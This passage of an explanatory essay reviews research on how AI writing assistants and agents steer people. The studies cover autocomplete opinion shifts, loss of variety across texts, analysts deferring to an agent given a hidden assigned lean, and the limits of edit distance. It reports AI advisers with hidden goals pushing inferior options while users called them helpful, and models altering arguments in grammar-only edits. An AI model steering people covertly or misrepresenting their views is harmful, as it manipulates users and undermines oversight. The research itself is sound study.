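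Bhat and colleagues describe three stages, the first of which they call attention capture. Suggestions appeared after the writer paused for a second or two, often while the writer was working out what to say next. One participant, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

The writer then decides whether to include the suggestion, mostly by asking whether she agrees with it, which demands much less than working out what she thinks. Several participants accepted sentences they would not have written themselves because they were well phrased or didn't contradict their argument. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Some participants checked suggestions less carefully as they went along. Two described coming to trust the assistant, and one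 of them recalled pressing tab without reading the whole sentence.

Finally, writers personalise the suggestions they accept. They shorten them, swap in words they use more often and add examples from their own lives. One participant deleted "overall" from the claim that "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The edit changed the meaning but kept the AI's framing. Another participant said of the rewritten suggestions, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." A personal anecdote in the final text can therefore look like independent thought when the writer added it to support the AI's point.

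Most participants nevertheless felt in control. One recognised that the text had drifted from a neutral position but was comfortable with that because they could always undo anything that seemed wrong. Participants could indeed delete whatever they liked, but, like the recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. Their confidence may even have made them less careful, because accepting a doubtful sentence seems harmless to someone who expects to fix it later.

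Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions, 462 of them without AI. The data are cleaned logs from the 2023 experiment, so the analysis adds detail to the earlier result but is not an independent replication. The cleaning removed about 17% of the sessions with AI but only 9% of those without, which makes the groups somewhat less comparable than the original randomly assigned groups.

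On average, people with the assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Reading suggestions took much of the time they saved on typing. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds per session, while in a simulation using the logs of people who wrote alone, pauses long enough to trigger suggestions totaled only 72 seconds. Bhat and colleagues attribute the difference of about 40 seconds to evaluating suggestions and consider this a conservative estimate.

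The researchers then sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and global connections. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the writer's essay covered it by 3.97. When only the text that writers typed themselves was counted, the odds rose by a factor of 1.65. For example, if 20% of writers would mention addiction anyway, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.97 gives odds of about 1, so about 50% would mention it. Multiplying by 1.65 gives odds of 0.41, so 29% would.

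These figures are correlations, and participants' writing probably also influenced the suggestions. The assistant continued whatever the participant had just written, so someone who started a sentence about addiction was likely to receive a suggestion about addiction. The differences between groups are stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' final text. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about the topics it suggested often, such as keeping in touch with friends and family.

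The result about self-written text is the most difficult for someone checking a sign-off, because a sentence that a reviewer typed from scratch may still be a reaction to something from the AI, as many of the users' own requirements were in the CoTrace conversations.

### Whether ordinary assistants also lean

All these experiments used older models that researchers had instructed to take a side. The 2023 experiment suggests that an ordinary assistant might have been less persuasive. Jakesch and colleagues found that when a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model began to follow the participant's opinion. To keep the model arguing for its assigned side, they had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Without such an instruction, an autocomplete may often reinforce what the writer already believes.

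But recent models can shift a text's stance without being told to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on contested subjects while preserving the voice and meaning of the original. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and measured the change from the original. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it made them more favourable on every topic tested except atheism, where it made them less favourable. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, with some exceptions.

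The main analysis included only rewrites that stayed on the author's side, so the measured changes are mostly in how strongly a post makes its case. No human writers took part, so the study can't show how many people would notice and undo the changes. Models' stated opinions were a poor guide to their edits, with a correlation of only 0.41. On atheism, for example, the models expressed a positive view but still tended to make posts less favourable to it.

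*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises earlier studies that also found effects beyond political opinion. People wrote more positive reviews when predictive text had a positive slant, and Indian authors who wrote with an AI described Indian festivals and food in more generic or exoticised terms. Longer suggestions, such as whole paragraphs, influenced opinions more than short ones. A complete draft may have even more influence, but reading one may also make it easier for the writer to see where the argument is going.

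### Fixation on examples in design

Designers call it "design fixation" when someone gets stuck on an early idea. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), participants saw an example of a chatbot's avatar, then sketched as many ideas for one as they could. Some could use Midjourney, which generates images from text, some could search for images on Google, and some had no help. Two raters who didn't know the purpose of the study counted how many of the example's features appeared in each participant's sketches.

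People who used Midjourney copied more from the example than people without help, and they produced fewer ideas, with less variety and originality. One possible reason, according to *Inkspire* (2025), is that people copied keywords from the design brief into their prompts, which limited the images they got back. Polished pictures may also be harder to move away from than rough sketches.

The experiment measured fixation on an example that every participant had seen, so it doesn't directly show that people fixate on the AI's own images. *Inkspire* also notes that experiments on generative AI and fixation have produced conflicting results, and that many studies find AI helps people come up with more ideas. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) raises the possibility that the systems themselves fixate, which would leave a designer choosing among variations on one idea. There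 is less evidence on images than on writing, and it is too weak to assume that any designer who starts from an AI image will stay close to it.

### Better stories that are more alike

An AI can improve each person's work and still make the work of a group less varied. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which plot ideas from an AI made individual stories more creative but reduced the variety across stories. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), people who used ChatGPT in another 2024 experiment, on brainstorming, had more ideas each, but their ideas overlapped more because the model proposed similar ones to different users.

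Researchers usually measure this by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content or style get similar numbers. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, score text *i* in a group of *n* texts as

*Y*(*i*) = (1 / (*n* − 1)) × Σ *S*(*i*, *j*)

where *S*(*i*, *j*) is the similarity between texts *i* and *j*, and the sum covers every other text in the group. For example, a story with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the two other stories in its group scores 0.6. A higher average score means a less varied group. The measure depends on which embedding the researchers choose, so Jo and Raghavan used seven embeddings as well as several measures based on wording.

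*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, estimates that working with AI reduces the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a substantial loss. It also found that GPT-3.5 consistently improved people's creative output, while the more capable GPT-4 brought no significant added benefit. Newer models don't seem to be solving this loss of diversity on their own. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared models released since 2023 and found that their answers to two sets of open-ended prompts had become more alike over time.

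AI can also make texts more alike when it edits people's existing writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT. They compared the students' own revisions with those of three recent models, which were given the same first drafts and expert feedback. The students made small changes in various directions, whereas the models made larger changes in a common direction. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, the models could alter the argument. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and Claude Haiku reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

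What the person contributes also matters. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories along a chain in which one contributor planned, another wrote, and others reviewed and revised the result twice. Each contributor saw only the writing prompt, the instructions and the previous contributor's work. Across 333 participants and about 150 chains, stories by AI alone scored higher for creativity than stories by people alone, but were less varied.

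Li and colleagues then put a person into one role in an otherwise all-AI chain. A human planner made the stories more varied without making them less creative, and the variety survived the later AI stages. A human reviser also added variety, but made the stories less creative. People who wrote or reviewed the first draft had much less effect on variety. One likely reason the planner's variety survived is that AI agents tended to keep and elaborate what they received, while people more often removed or transformed it.

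Using more than one assistant may also help. In a writing experiment reported in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), AI improved the quality of essays, but two assistants with specialised roles preserved more variety in ideas than a single general assistant. The two setups differed in both the number of assistants and their roles, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

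Less variety matters when an organisation wants several independent opinions, as with the three departments that consult the same AI system about an investment. But a hospital may want its doctors to give similar advice, and a parking notice doesn't need to be original.

### Writers who go their own way

Some people resist AI suggestions, and several experiments found little effect on those who use AI lightly. In the interviews by Bhat and colleagues, three of the 19 participants found the assistant mainly intrusive. One thought its suggestions were too generic to express an opinion. The trained writer disliked where they were taking the text and typed faster so that fewer would appear. Another noticed the suggestions' positive slant and decided not to use them.

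Rejecting a suggestion doesn't always remove its influence. The participant who had spotted the slant began arguing against the AI's points, and a second also described wanting to push back. They kept their own conclusions, but the AI's suggestions had partly determined what they argued about. This is still much better for oversight than adopting the AI's conclusion.

Abdulhai and colleagues also found large differences between users. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Twelve of the 55 refused to use it for their essays, and others used it only for information or advice. Altogether, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of people without access.

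The heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely, in relative terms, to take a neutral position than those of people without access to the AI. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without AI. But participants chose how much to use the AI, and those with no strong view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write, so the study can't show how much of the neutrality the AI caused.

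The strongest evidence that people can move away from a draft comes from two preregistered trials by Jo and Raghavan using GPT-5 mini. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half of the participants in each trial could use the AI freely. Most of this group asked for at least one complete draft (91% for stories and 83% for pitches), so the trials resemble finishing an AI draft more closely than the autocomplete experiments do.

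The first AI drafts were strikingly alike, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up in". But people rarely submitted them unchanged. On average across the embedding measures, the drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the final texts were. Editing and further prompting therefore recovered much of the lost variety, but in 19 of 28 comparisons the final texts were still significantly more alike than those of people who wrote alone. For stories, the remaining similarity was in content and style, while the gap in wording between the two groups had largely disappeared.

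The researchers also varied how participants could earn a bonus. Half competed on originality, and the other half had to meet a standard of technical quality. Among people who wrote pitches with AI, those competing on originality produced more varied work on six of seven embedding measures. The results for stories mostly pointed the same way but weren't statistically significant. People competing on originality kept using the AI but copied less of its text, and their work scored somewhat lower for technical quality. An employer who rewards speed and polish may therefore get more anchoring than one who rewards independent thinking.

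Most people kept either a lot of the AI's text or very little, a split that the averages hide. In the story trial, those who kept little wrote stories about as varied as those by people who wrote alone, while those who kept a lot accounted for most of the similarity. The story writers had also planned without AI for up to five minutes before they started, which may have helped them keep their own ideas.

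Familiarity with AI did not seem to protect people from being steered by it. Participants who kept more of the AI's text reported more experience of writing with AI, averaging 1.84 on a five-point scale in the story trial, compared with 1.26 for those who kept less. They also asked for more partial edits, so they could easily have looked more attentive. Those who kept less were more likely to ask for a full draft, read it and then write something else.

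## Testing whether experts defer to an AI on judgement calls

Someone paid $1.50 to write a short post about social media may not care much what the post ends up arguing. Professional analysts have training, working habits and a reputation to protect, so they might be better at resisting an AI's suggestions. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested this in the October 2026 trial that prompted Foss's essay. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, to carry out a realistic analysis with an AI agent. Coin flips determined which side the agent argued for.

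### Five choices about a farming cooperative

The participants acted as lead analysts for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises an advisory service for its members. They had to recommend either extending the service to every farm or discontinuing it. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, the board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3–4%. Each analyst submitted an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

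Farms joined the service voluntarily, so the ones that used it may already have been better run. Analysts can account for this in several defensible ways, and they also have to decide how to define "productivity". *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a diagram of the five decisions, each with two defensible options.

| Decision | The two options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
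| Outcome | Yield per unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | Whether a bigger harvest counts as a success if it also cost more |
| Comparison method | Levels adjustment (compare how productive the two groups of farms are, allowing for their other differences), or difference-in-differences (compare how much each group changed) | How the analysis handles farms that were already doing well |
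| Farms covered | The full membership, or enrolled farms only | Whether the answer applies to farms that never asked for advice |
| Weighting | By production, or one farm one vote | How much large farms dominate the result |
| Recommendation | Discontinue, or roll out | What the board hears |

Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5%, but farms spend more to get that increase, so yield per dollar of operating cost rises by only 1%. The service then meets the board's threshold if the analyst measures yield per hectare but not if they measure yield per dollar, and neither choice is a mistake.

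KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. For each participant and each decision, a hidden instruction told the agent which of the defensible options to favour. The agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the participants suspected that someone had set the agent's position in advance.

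### Working out the flip rate

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so participants would have matched it about 50% of the time if the agent's preference had made no difference.

The flip rate turns this into a measure of influence. For a decision between options A and B, it is

flip rate = *P*(chooses A | agent leans to A) − *P*(chooses A | agent leans to B)

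If 86% of analysts agree with the agent whichever option it favours, then 86% choose A when it favours A and 14% choose A when it favours B. The flip rate is the difference between these shares, 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points. Herdağdelen and colleagues report this effect when they average the four decisions with equal weight (p < 0.001). The flip rate would be the same if agreement were unequal, with 96% following a lean to A and 76% following a lean to B (96 − 24 = 72).

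The 86% includes choices that analysts would have made anyway, so it overstates the share that the agent influenced. Suppose the same people made one decision twice, once with the agent leaning towards A and once with it leaning towards B. Some would choose A both times, some would choose B both times, and some would follow the agent both times. If nobody goes against the agent on purpose, the only split that fits the figures is 14% who always choose A, 14% who always choose B, and 72% who follow the agent. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent agrees with its followers and with one of the two 14% groups, which adds up to 86%. About one agreement in six (14 of the 86 percentage points) is therefore a coincidence.

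A few analysts may have reacted against the AI's lean, like the writer who argued against the AI's points after noticing its slant. Each of them cancels out one follower in the calculation, so at least 72% of choices followed the lean. The flip rate doesn't show which analysts were followers, because each analyst made each decision only once.

The flip rate also counts more than strict deference, because it includes analysts who found the agent's reasons convincing as well as those who carried on without reading them. Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that participants may have been "persuaded or went along". I expect the difference to matter less for oversight than it first appears to, because a coin flip set the agent's position, and the agent could have persuaded the same analyst of the opposite.

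The agent's influence came largely from presenting one side. According to KIberblick, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and participants often didn't ask. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. On 77%, the agent stated a position before the participant took one, and many participants probably had no opinion by then. This looks like anchoring as much as deferring, but the trial had no human colleague for comparison, so it can't separate the two.

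### When the analyst already had a view

An analyst with no opinion about weighting loses little by adopting the agent's. But some participants had committed to an option, and a coin flip then determined whether the agent agreed with them. When it disagreed, 60% switched. That was 53 percentage points more than among participants whose agent agreed with them (p < 0.001), which implies that about 7% of that group switched.

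Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is often sensible. But who heard the opposing argument was random, so worse first choices don't explain why these people switched. The result probably comes from a minority of the roughly 200 analytical choices, because the agent often spoke first, and its size is less certain than that of the 72-point effect.

凤凰网 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not consistently reduce the AI's influence. With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate reduction from any of these factors. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis, so they were experts only in a limited sense. An agronomist with a decade of experience might have been influenced less.

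*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Twenty professionals with varying skill in data science thought aloud while they used an AI agent to complete a hiring test from a major US company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task into parts and examine what the agent had done. The two studies are compatible, because an expert can find the error in an invalid solution but may stop checking a choice once they see that it is defensible.

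### From the analysis to the recommendation

The agent's lean had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 7% of trials, which is above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

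The trial can't distinguish a modest influence from none, so it doesn't show that the analysts kept control of the recommendation. Each person made only one, so the comparison involved about 25 people per lean. A simple comparison would need roughly 130 per lean to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 17-point effect.

Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate didn't support, such as a rollout after estimating a gain of 1%. The estimated effect was 23 points, but this was even less certain (p = 0.110). Perhaps the recommendation was harder to shift because the board's threshold tied it to the estimate. An analyst who has calculated a gain of 1% has a clear reason to resist a rollout, but no equally clear reason to resist a different weighting.

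But the agent had already influenced the choices behind that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict each analyst's recommendation to the board from the agent's leans on the four analytical decisions, which had been set at random. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Predictions based on the leans, with no information about the analyst, were right 82% of the time, which is about ten more correct predictions out of 50.

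This result deserves less weight than the 72 points. Four leans can combine in 16 ways, which leaves about three analysts per combination, and a pattern in so few people can weaken or disappear in a second sample. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because the four decisions determine the estimate and the estimate largely determines the recommendation. A manager who reserves only the final decision for a human may give that person formal authority but little influence over the outcome.

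The trial affects how to interpret Anthropic's earlier finding that users make about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions. If an analyst types "use difference-in-differences" after the agent has argued for it, a classifier can reasonably label the decision as hers, even though the coin flip may have determined it. Such cases may be becoming more common, since data analysis and writing grew from about 10% to 20% of those sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

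### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

The analysts may have been right to feel ownership. They were asked about the recommendation, where the agent had the least direct influence, and an analyst who weighs an estimate against a threshold has done some real work. But she may not know how much the agent contributed to the estimate.

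When participants had to justify their choices in writing, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Some of this overlap would have occurred without the agent's influence, because textbooks list the same limited set of reasons to prefer difference-in-differences, but the nearly verbatim passages are harder to explain that way.

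Participants who didn't mention the agent weren't necessarily being evasive either. People who have to justify a method normally give a reason for it, and "the agent suggested it" isn't one. So a reviewer who reads a sound explanation learns little about where the choice came from. Turner wants to be able to explain, before signing an analysis, why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under alternatives. Many participants could probably have explained the fit by repeating the agent's arguments. Asking how the conclusions might change is a better test, because an agent that has argued for only one option hasn't supplied that answer.

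People failed to acknowledge this kind of influence long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment that gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had an average of seven to nine years of experience, but the listed prices anchored them as heavily as they anchored undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. Experience seems to have made the estate agents better at explaining their valuations, but no less influenced by the listed price.

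### The analysts who worked without AI

According to 凤凰网, the trial also found that 55% of analyses by people working without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those by people who used it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. For a client, avoiding a seriously flawed analysis may matter far more than having a person choose independently between two sound methods.

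These figures are weaker evidence than the flip rate. The coin flips assigned leans among people who all had the agent, and 凤凰网's report doesn't describe random assignment to working with or without it. If the researchers recruited the two groups separately, differences in skill, motivation or pay could account for some of the 49-point gap. The gap is large enough that the agent very probably helped, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much.

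An agent can also remove coding errors from an analysis while making the judgement calls in it, and an employer who counts only the errors will see a clear improvement. Whether a person's edits then make the work better or worse is a separate question.

### How far the result carries

All the evidence comes from one task with synthetic data. In other tasks, analysts might feel strongly about the options or see their consequences more easily. No real farm depended on the answer, and people may examine an analysis more closely when they will have to defend it to a board. They may also examine it less closely when they have other reports due, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

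The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, which limits their freedom to pick the calculation with the most striking result, but they did so after the first 17 participants, about a third of the total, had begun. The timing matters most for results near the threshold of significance, such as the one for the recommendation. No reasonable change of method is likely to eliminate the finding of 86% agreement with a coin flip.

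Anthropic tested its own agent, Claude Code. The finding about deference is awkward for the company and the finding about errors is flattering, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain both. An outside team should still repeat the trial, preferably with another company's agent.

The most serious limitation is that the researchers told the agent which side to take. An ordinary agent might present both options and let the analyst choose, which could make the flip rate much lower. However, ordinary agents also have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned position, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Five two-way choices have 32 possible combinations, so random choice would produce any given one only about 3% of the time. This shows that the model has consistent preferences, but not how hard it would push a person to accept them.

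An employer could measure the flip rate among its own staff. It would need exercises where specialists consider both options defensible, and an agent that it can randomly set to favour either one. With 20 independent choices under each setting, a flip rate of 72 points would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way, which is imprecise but enough to distinguish heavy influence from none.

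### Why harmless deference can add up

If two options are equally defensible, an analyst who follows the agent doesn't make the analysis worse. She saves time for the parts of the work that have right and wrong answers, and the agent's choice may reflect more knowledge of the methods than she has. A junior analyst who accepts a senior colleague's choice of weighting does much the same, and few people would call that a failure of judgement.

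This defence assumes that the agent's option is as good as the alternative, which the researchers ensured in the trial. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option. The 233 participants rated their options in everyday financial and emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an adviser. The advisers with the hidden goal raised the odds of users preferring the inferior option roughly five- to eightfold, and at least three-quarters of their users still called them helpful. The participants weren't experts working in their own field, but the experiment gives little reason to think that people follow an AI only when its advice is sound.

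Herdağdelen and colleagues have another reply, which applies even when every option is sound. Deferring may be reasonable for each analyst and still produce a false consensus when many of them defer to the same model. Suppose ten teams evaluate similar schemes and each must choose between two defensible methods. If every team is equally likely to pick either, all ten will agree about once in 500 times. If they all use an agent that favours the same method, and each team follows it 86% of the time, all ten will choose that method about 22% of the time, and on average between eight and nine will. A reader who sees nine of the ten teams using the same method may take it as the profession's considered view, when the teams have mostly repeated one model's preference.

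Human disagreement isn't always worth preserving. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares two AI coding agents with 71 research teams that had studied whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The human teams' estimates leaned toward their prior beliefs about immigration. With an anti-immigration belief in the prompt, the agents' average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Many readers would prefer an estimate that doesn't depend on the analyst's politics, but the spread among the human teams at least made it obvious that the answer depended on who did the analysis. Ten nearly identical estimates from one agent could rest on equally debatable choices and look much more certain.

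Herdağdelen and colleagues extend this concern to AI safety research. A researcher using Claude to study how often Claude misbehaves has to decide what counts as misbehaviour, which sessions to sample, and whether the average or the worst case matters more. If the model tends to suggest a milder definition, it can make an honest case for it, and an outside evaluator using the same model may reach the same reassuring figure. Checking the code won't reveal the problem, because the code is correct. A second evaluation adds more if the evaluators make those choices before consulting the model. Switching to another company's model may add less than they hope, because models' answers to open-ended prompts have become more alike.

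## Reading the edits people make to AI drafts

Few organisations will ever randomise an agent's lean, but most already log how often staff accept a suggestion, how often they approve an agent's request and how much of a draft they change before it goes out. These figures are easy to collect, but people interpret them in opposite ways. A manager who worries about rubber-stamping sees a low edit rate as a warning, while the team that bought the software sees it as proof that the drafts are good.

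### How edit distance works

Edit distance counts the character or word changes needed to turn the draft into the final text. The classic version, which Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965, is the smallest number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace. Longer texts tend to need more changes, so software often converts the count into a ratio between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). RapidFuzz's *Levenshtein module*, the documentation of a Python library, defines its ratio using insertions and deletions only, so replacing a character counts as two changes. The formula is

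ratio = 1 − *D* / (*m* + *n*)

where *m* and *n* are the lengths of the two texts and *D* is the number of characters inserted or deleted.

Suppose an AI drafts the label "Take with food." for a bottle of tablets. One pharmacist changes it to "Take without food." and another to "Have at mealtimes." The draft has 15 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, and both final labels have 18, so *m* + *n* is 33 each time. The first pharmacist inserts three characters, which gives a ratio of 1 − 3/33, or 0.91. The second keeps only six of the draft's characters in their original order, deletes nine and inserts 12, which gives 1 − 21/33, or 0.36.

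| Final label | Characters inserted or deleted | Ratio | Words changed | What the patient does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take without food. | 3 | 0.91 | 1 of 3 | The opposite of the draft |
| Have at mealtimes. | 21 | 0.36 | 3 of 3 | The same as the draft |

A manager who used the ratio to find the important edits would pick the wrong label. The problem gets worse in longer documents. Adding the same three characters to a 700-character letter would give a ratio of about 0.998.

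The table also shows why percentages from different products are hard to compare. Changing "with" to "without" alters 9% of the label under the character formula but 33% under a word count. Neither figure measures effort. Do and colleagues cite research on correcting machine translations, which found that small changes can take a lot of judgement and large ones can be mostly mechanical.

### Light edits to text that misrepresents the writer

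People who edit a draft very little may do so because it already says what they mean. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,501 UK adults in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. Each participant considered three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, and for each one rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the list or the participant's own paragraph. Participants had to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, then choose which of the two paragraphs they would use to explain their view to someone.

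They edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs. The median Levenshtein ratio was 0.96, which must describe only the edited paragraphs, because the median for all paragraphs would be 1. By the formula above, a ratio of 0.96 is like replacing about 30 characters, or five words, in a 750-character paragraph.

The writers preferred the AI's version 63% of the time and their own 16% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. Convenience is unlikely to explain their preference for the AI's version, because they had already written their own paragraphs. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words did.

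Röttger and colleagues then asked 10,017 other people to read the paragraphs, without mentioning AI, and give their impressions of the text and its writer. The main comparison used the AI paragraphs with the writers' edits and excluded cases where writers had preferred their own version. The AI paragraphs gave a different impression on all 29 measures. On 100-point scales, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, and their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. The odds of readers placing the writers in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high.

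With 2.9 million ratings, even trivial differences are statistically detectable, and some of the 29 were trivial, such as a 0.7-point drop in how fearful the writer seemed. But some writers' paragraphs changed much more than the averages show. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, compared with fewer than 3 points for those who already sounded confident. Those who had sounded unsure usually approved the firmer version.

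Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that the AI's help made those impressions less accurate. This suggests that writers didn't accept the AI's text simply because it expressed their views better. Many writers also objected to the kind of change they had let through. On average, they rated the acceptability of AI making their writing clearer at 81 out of 100, but rated making their political views seem more extreme at only 35.

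Giving the model more material reduced the shift in impressions but didn't eliminate it. Across the 20 measures with a 100-point scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's rating, 10.2 points when it had the list of reasons, and about 5 or 6 points when it had a full paragraph to rewrite or improve.

Warnings didn't help either. In a second experiment, 669 new writers did the same task, and most had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing and again before choosing a version. These writers were randomly assigned a notice describing changes that people tend to welcome, changes they tend to dislike, or both. Writers who saw no notice edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time. No notice changed either figure by a statistically significant amount. Warnings about biased autocomplete similarly failed to stop opinions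 from shifting.

Röttger and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people prefer the AI's writing. A notice that AI tends to make opinions sound more extreme doesn't show the writer which sentence was affected. Someone can know about the tendency and still miss it in a paragraph that reads well.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained models to predict how readers would perceive a writer's stance. They then had the AI produce several versions of each paragraph and selected the one whose predicted stance was closest to that of the writer's own text. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it also reduced how often writers preferred the AI's version, from 58.9% to 48.8%. The more faithful paragraphs also seemed less clear and less confident, so the writers may not have been choosing exaggeration for its own sake. Still,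 a company that adjusted its AI's drafts to raise acceptance rates could easily make them less faithful.

The exaggeration also affected readers. In a game with real money, people entrusted 1.6p more of a 20p stake to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs than to writers who had worked alone. AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further towards the position they argued for. Both effects were much larger for paragraphs where the AI had changed impressions of the writer most. Paragraphs where it had changed those impressions little were no more persuasive than the writers' own.

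The participants were paid volunteers writing for strangers, and a councillor with her name on a leaflet would probably edit more. The models also date from 2025. But participants were explicitly told to keep editing until the text reflected their opinion, and most reviewers at work get no such instruction.

### Heavy edits that keep the draft's character

People can also make many changes to a draft and still end up with a text close to the original. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, recruited 297 people with a background in computer science and gave each three abstracts to prepare for an imaginary conference. Some received the published abstracts of real papers, and others received abstracts that GPT-4o had written from the same findings. Participants had reason to take care, because they earned a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted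 one of their abstracts, chosen at random.

When participants didn't know who had written the abstracts, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI's abstracts than in the human ones. Readability seems to explain much of this difference. People edited an abstract less if they found it easy to read, whoever had written it, and they rated the AI's abstracts as slightly more readable.

Participants with doctorates, by contrast, made larger edits to the AI's abstracts. Hazra and colleagues suggest that academic experience helps people recognise the quirks of AI writing, while less experienced editors mistake fluency for quality. That is plausible, but people with doctorates may also have stronger opinions about style, and we can't separate the two explanations using edit distance.

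The lighter editing did no obvious harm. Reviewers, who didn't know the source, accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is encouraging for organisations that mainly want a competent abstract with less work.

Telling participants where an abstract came from didn't make them edit AI text more. When they knew a person had written the abstract, their average edit fell from 310 characters to 248. The average for AI abstracts also fell, but the drop could have been chance. The amount of editing in this trial therefore showed no sign that an "AI-generated" label leads to closer review, though managers may expect it to.

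The experiment also recorded every keystroke. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed 869 of the editing sessions and counted an average of about 300 edit actions per abstract. This count doesn't measure how much the text changed, since someone who types a ten-letter word and then deletes it has performed 20 actions and changed nothing. But it does show that participants were actively editing, which rules out the simplest kind of rubber-stamping.

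Yet all this editing left the AI and human abstracts as different as before. The AI's abstracts originally had clearer subjects and verbs and tidier sentences, while the human abstracts connected ideas better from one sentence to the next. Editing did make the AI's abstracts somewhat more economical and a little less clear about who did what. These comparisons rely on scores from grammatical formulas, which would not detect an edit that corrected a scientific claim.

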